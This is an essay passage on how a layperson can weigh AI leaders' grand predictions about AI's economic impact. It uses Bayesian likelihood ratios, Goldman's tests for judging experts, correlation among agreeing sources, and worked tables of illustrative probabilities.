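### The promises that nobody remembers

Survivorship bias makes technology builders' predictions look more reliable than they are, because people remember the early predictions about electricity and forget similar ones about inventions that are now forgotten. Suppose the builders of 100 technologies each predict an impact like electricity's, and one of the technologies delivers it. Someone who hears one of these predictions should give it a 1% chance of coming true, the same chance as before hearing it, because a prediction that every builder makes doesn't help identify which technology will succeed.

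A promise is worth more if the builders of lesser technologies usually keep quiet:

| Builders of the 99 lesser technologies who promise the same | Chance that a given promise comes true |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |

The table is based on the assumption that the builders of a great technology always make the promise. The examples of Preece and Wilbur Wright suggest that builders often don't. If they made it only half the time, the 9% would fall to about 5%.

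We can't tell from history which row is right, because nobody has listed the technologies and recorded what their builders said at the time. Grand promises are not rare. In 2001 Dean Kamen said that his Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. The company stopped making it in 2020, after selling about 140,000. But the makers of windscreen wipers, which Silver puts at Level 5, presumably made no such promises. A grand promise therefore helps to distinguish an ambitious technology from one like wipers, but it helps much less in predicting which ambitious technologies will succeed, because their builders all make grand promises.

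AI's sales do distinguish it from most of those inventions. Strauss spoke three years before the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States opened, and Kamen spoke before anyone could buy a Segway. Anthropic already has annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. Suppose that the one great technology is sure to sell this well and that only 9 of the 99 lesser ones do. Knowing that a technology has sold this well then raises the chance that it is the great one from 1% to 10%. If all 100 builders made the same promise, that increase comes entirely from the sales.

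But large sales don't distinguish AI from the technologies ranked just below electricity. Meta took in more than $160 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising on social media, which Silver puts in the high 7s. AI has grown much faster. Facebook took about 15 years to reach the revenue that Anthropic reached in roughly five. That speed is good evidence that adoption will take less time than it did for electric motors, but weaker evidence about the eventual size of the effect, because customers can also leave quickly and can reverse even heavy investments. American electricity companies ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the early 1970s, less than twenty years after Strauss's promise, and then cancelled many of them.

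## How should a developer's statement change a listener's estimate?

A listener should decide how far to move their estimate by asking how much more likely a developer would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. They can't look up how much to trust promises about AI, because nobody has recorded how often grand promises about new technologies come true.

### Five tests for a layperson

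In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how people who can't judge a question themselves can choose between experts who disagree about it. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't check experts' premises but can see whether they answer each other's objections. Goldman treats this as weak evidence because a fluent speaker may just be a practised debater. Amodei does better than Pichai on this test because he gives an argument and discusses the obstacles to it, while Pichai gives no argument for his remark about fire. But economists have answers to Amodei, so a layperson who followed the whole exchange would see no clear winner.

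Agreement among developers is weaker evidence than it looks because they share colleagues and read the same research. Prizes and academic posts reflect other experts' judgment, but only of a particular skill. LeCun's Turing Award is good evidence that he can design AI systems, but it reveals very little about his ability to forecast productivity.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, but a reader should still be less impressed by a company's favourable report. AI leaders have much more money at stake. Goldman worries even more about biases across a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, because outsiders who ask a second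 expert will hear the same exaggeration.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but they can see whether it happens when astronomers said it would. Developers have a mixed record on AI's capabilities and hardly any record on its economic effects, so their track record is least useful for judging the claim about electricity.

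### What one statement is worth

Goldman's tests show which way to lean but not how far. For that, he uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

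Take the claim that AI will exceed electricity's class by 2040, meaning that it will reach Level 9 or 10 on the Technological Richter Scale. Experts gave this an average probability of 35% in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. That is the starting point, and the other numbers in this example are illustrative:

1. A probability of 35% means odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.
2. If the claim is true, the leader of an AI company would make it in public with probability 0.95.
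3. If the claim is false, the leader would still make it with probability 0.80.
4. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.
5. The new odds are 0.54 × 1.19, or about 0.64, which is a probability of 39%.

The statement therefore raises the estimate by only 4 percentage points. The listener doesn't have to decide whether leaders are honest, because the 0.80 covers both those who exaggerate and those who are sincerely mistaken.

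With the same numbers, listeners would learn much more from a leader's refusal to make the claim than from the claim itself. The leader would stay silent with probability 0.05 if the claim were true and 0.20 if it were false. That ratio of 0.25 would lower the estimate from 35% to 12%. For example, if Pichai withdrew his comparison with electricity, that would be far stronger evidence than his repeating it.

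A statement that is three times as likely to be made if the claim is true as if it is false would raise an estimate of 35% to 62%. Stronger language doesn't by itself make a statement better evidence. "Ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution" is a bolder claim than "more profound than electricity", but it is better evidence only if people who are wrong about AI are noticeably less likely to make it than people who are right.

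### Ten leaders or one opinion?

If ten leaders made the statement independently, the listener could multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times, which would raise the estimate to 75%. If nine of them were repeating the first, the estimate would still be 39%.

Goldman proves this by splitting the likelihood ratio in two. Suppose that X makes a claim and Y agrees:

combined ratio = [P(X makes the claim, if true) / P(X makes the claim, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

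If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true whether Y always agrees with X or does so only 40% of the time.

Goldman describes two ways in which one person's agreement with another can add evidence. The second person can reach the conclusion independently, as a laboratory does when it runs its own experiment, or can examine the first person's reasons and be ready to reject them. A company that measured productivity at its own customers' offices would add to Amodei's evidence, but an executive who had read Amodei's essay and found it inspiring probably would not.

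Most real cases lie between independence and copying. A common formula converts n related opinions into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between any two opinions. It should measure how much people share mistakes, because accurate people also agree by being right. With ten leaders and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

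Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for equally accurate experts whose forecasts follow bell curves. In his model, ten matching forecasts justify the same change in the logarithm of the odds as 1.2 independent ones, so the listener can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of 1.2. Applied to the example, the formula gives:

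| Correlation | Effective number of leaders | Estimate after ten statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 removes most of the benefit of asking ten people. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a formula for how copying can produce such correlations. If everyone copies the same opinion leader with some probability, and all of them would be equally likely to make the claim on their own, the correlation between any two followers is the square of that probability. Copying the leader half the time therefore produces a correlation of 0.25, and copying about 89% of the time produces 0.8.

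However many people speak, they count as no more than 1/r independent speakers, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand leaders would count as at most 1.25 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that the most that related sources can add tends to be remarkably low.

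Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement. Nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimous agreement among people who learned from the same sources may be similarly misleading.

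The effective number is only a rough guide for yes-or-no statements, because it leaves out how the copying happens. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members, with some probability, all copy one answer and otherwise decide separately. If ten leaders behaved this way, with a copying probability of 0.8, their unanimous statement would raise the estimate to about 42%, slightly more than the 40% in the table.

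Nobody has measured the correlation among AI leaders' predictions, because that would require many forecasts with known results. The correlation is below 1, since the leaders openly disagree about dates and methods. It is probably high for the general claim that AI will transform the world, which hardly any of them dispute.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The worked example makes a mistake by starting from the experts' 35% and then adjusting it for the leaders' statement, because the experts had already heard the leaders' views. Pichai had been comparing AI with electricity for more than seven years when the LEAP survey began, and Amodei's essay about medicine was well known. If these statements influenced the panel, a listener who raises the 35% because of them counts them twice.

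Suppose the experts would have said 31% if no leader had ever spoken, and then multiplied the odds by the ratio of 1.19 to reach 35%. On these assumptions, 35% is also the right estimate for a listener, because applying the ratio again would raise it to 39% without any new evidence.

Kahn deals with the problem by treating what the experts and the listener all know as a common starting point and counting it once, however many experts there are. He notes that people often omit this correction when they combine independent forecasts. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) analysed the same problem for experts who share only some of their evidence.

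Nobody knows how large the correction should be for AI. Murphy and colleagues point out that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence, so the panel didn't adopt the leaders' views. But a panelist who ignored the leaders and one who gave them a little weight could both answer 35%. A researcher could search the 1.7 million words the panelists wrote to explain their forecasts for references to the leaders' claims.

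Experts can also influence each other. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research showing that people give more similar answers when they see one another's predictions, which can make the group less accurate. LEAP's panelists can see their panel's earlier results.

A listener who starts from the panel's figure should change it only in response to evidence the panel lacked, or if the panel seems to have given the leaders too much or too little weight. A leader who repeats an old claim provides almost no new evidence. A leader who reports an unpublished measurement provides some, but less if the panelists already expected a similar result.

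### Taking an average instead

A simpler method is to average the two sides' probabilities. Suppose that a developer gives the claim 90%, outsiders give it 35%, and the listener assigns the developer a weight of one quarter:

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 35% = 49% (rounded)

This method doesn't require the listener to imagine what developers would say if they were wrong, but it does require the developer to state a probability, which Pichai, for example, has not done. The weight also gives the developer more influence than it appears to, because moving from 35% to 49% is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. To match the ratio of 1.19, the developer's weight would have to be about 7%.

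Averaging also handles independent evidence badly. In one of Kahn's examples, the listener starts at 50% and two slightly overconfident experts say 70% and 80%. If the experts have almost the same evidence, the combined estimate should be 76%, close to the average. If their evidence is independent, it should be 88%, higher than either forecast, because each expert has evidence that the other lacks. An average can never exceed the highest forecast. Averaging is still reasonable for combining forecasts from people who share most of their information, as AI forecasters seem to.

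Ideally, a listener would base the weight on how accurate developers and outsiders have been in the past, but far too few results exist. Suppose developers had given a 90% chance, and outsiders a 35% chance, to each of a long series of unrelated events. If the right weight for developers is one quarter, about 49% of the events should happen, and if it is one half, about 62% should. It would typically take about 80 events to favor one of these weights over the other by odds of 20 to 1. Only a handful of developers' forecasts about AI's effects on society have come due, and several of those were too vague to score.

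Evidence from other subjects is also thin. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds little research comparing specialists with generalists such as superforecasters on long-run questions, but describes the existing research as slightly favouring the superforecasters. In one survey about the effects of economic development projects two to nine years later, superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges that contained the true effects. This is evidence about impact rather than capability, but the academics did not run the projects, so they resemble outside economists more than AI developers.

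Repeated surveys could eventually help listeners choose better weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP, one such survey, may show which experts change their minds appropriately in response to new evidence. Until then, choosing a weight of one quarter instead of one tenth is a judgement that no data can confirm.

### Which statements are worth most?

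Goldman doesn't rank types of statement, but his tests suggest a ranking, which the table applies to the claim about electricity's class. The probabilities are illustrative. Each row assumes that the listener starts at 35% and that the statement is new to them and directly supports the claim.

| Type of statement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | New estimate |
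|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated superlative | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 39% |
| Dated prediction | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Internal measurement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 52% |
| Forecast by someone with a good scored record | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 57% |
| Statement against the speaker's interest | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 62% |

Undated superlatives deserve the least weight because leaders can make them whether or not they are right, and can never be proven wrong. Naming a date is riskier, so people who doubt a claim should be less willing to do it. A date adds only modest weight, though, because Musk has named many and suffered little for missing them.

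An internal measurement is better evidence still, because a company has less control over the result than over what its chief executive says. But the company designs the test and decides whether to publish the result. A listener who knew that a company published only one result in ten would have to lower the ratio considerably.

A good scored record is more valuable because it shows how closely the speaker's earlier probabilities matched what happened, but the record has to cover similar questions.

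A developer's statement against their own interest is strong evidence because they had a reason not to make it. Such statements rarely support the claim that AI's impact will exceed electricity's, since nearly everyone who sells AI benefits when people believe it. Developers' admissions about AI's economic effects more often count against it, like Karpathy's remark that most professionals still see only a modest benefit. If such an admission is one and a half times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, it lowers the estimate from 35% to about 26%.

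The listener has to work out the speaker's interest. When Altman rejects talk of a jobs apocalypse, he may be conceding that AI is less powerful than he thought, or trying to calm voters and regulators. The remark goes against his interest only if he gains more from alarming people than from reassuring them, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

The ranking can also mislead when a statement is about AI's capabilities rather than its impact. Even a very convincing test result should barely change the estimate of a listener who already expects capable AI and mainly doubts that people will use it well.

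### Are the probabilities invented?

An obvious objection to the method is that the listener makes up most of the numbers. The 0.80 in the worked example isn't a measurement of anything, and a different choice gives a different answer:

| Chance that a leader would make the claim if it were false | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 51% |
| 0.65 | 1.46 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 39% |
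| 0.95 | 1 | 35% |

The objection is correct that the 39% figure is falsely precise, but the table still limits what a listener can reasonably conclude. If a listener starts at 35% and thinks there is at least a 50% chance that leaders would make the claim even if it were false, one statement can't justify an estimate above 52%. That limit holds even if leaders would be certain to make the claim if it were true. Moving from 35% to 80% after a single interview requires assuming that mistaken leaders hardly ever say such things, which the history of AI predictions contradicts.

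People who refuse to choose a number still assume how much weight a statement deserves. Dismissing it entirely amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, and accepting it without question to a very large one. Writing the number down at least lets others challenge it.

Listeners can also choose the numbers to get the answer they want, which is more worrying. A sceptic can pick 0.95 and a believer 0.50, and both will feel they have reasoned carefully. Using the same numbers for comparable speakers in other industries helps to prevent this. A sceptic who gives Amodei a ratio of 1 should be prepared to give the same ratio to the founder of a solar company with similar evidence and a similar shareholding. A believer should check whether the ratio that supports Amodei would also have supported Strauss when he promised cheap nuclear power.

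The method also can't make people agree if they start far apart. With a ratio of 1.19, someone who begins at 10% should end at about 12%, and someone who begins at 60% should end at about 64%, even though both respond to the statement in the same way.

### Acting on small probabilities

Another objection is that listeners shouldn't wait to be convinced when so much is at stake. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, assuming slow progress, and even that could justify expensive precautions.

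This is a good argument about what to do, and it doesn't conflict with the method. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of anything people value, and a precaution would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves 10 units on average, so it is worth giving up 5 units for, even to someone who is 98% sure that the catastrophe won't happen.

The stakes don't make the catastrophe more likely, though. A developer's warning with a ratio of 1.19 raises a probability of 2% to only about 2.4%, but a precaution that halves the risk would now save about 12 units instead of 10. A weak statement can therefore matter to someone deciding how much to spend on safety, even if it hardly changes what they expect to happen.

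The argument becomes dangerous if the listener considers only the stakes. Anyone can describe a larger disaster or a better cure, so a government that considered only the size of the predicted effect would give the most money to whoever made the most extreme prediction. It also has to ask how likely each speaker would be to make the claim if it were false, and what else it could do with the money.

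The claim that AI will have a greater impact than electricity usually affects more ordinary decisions, such as what to study or how to invest a pension. People can lose a lot either by preparing for a transformation that doesn't come or by ignoring one that does. The difference between an estimate of 39% and one of 62% therefore matters much more for these decisions than for insurance against a catastrophe.
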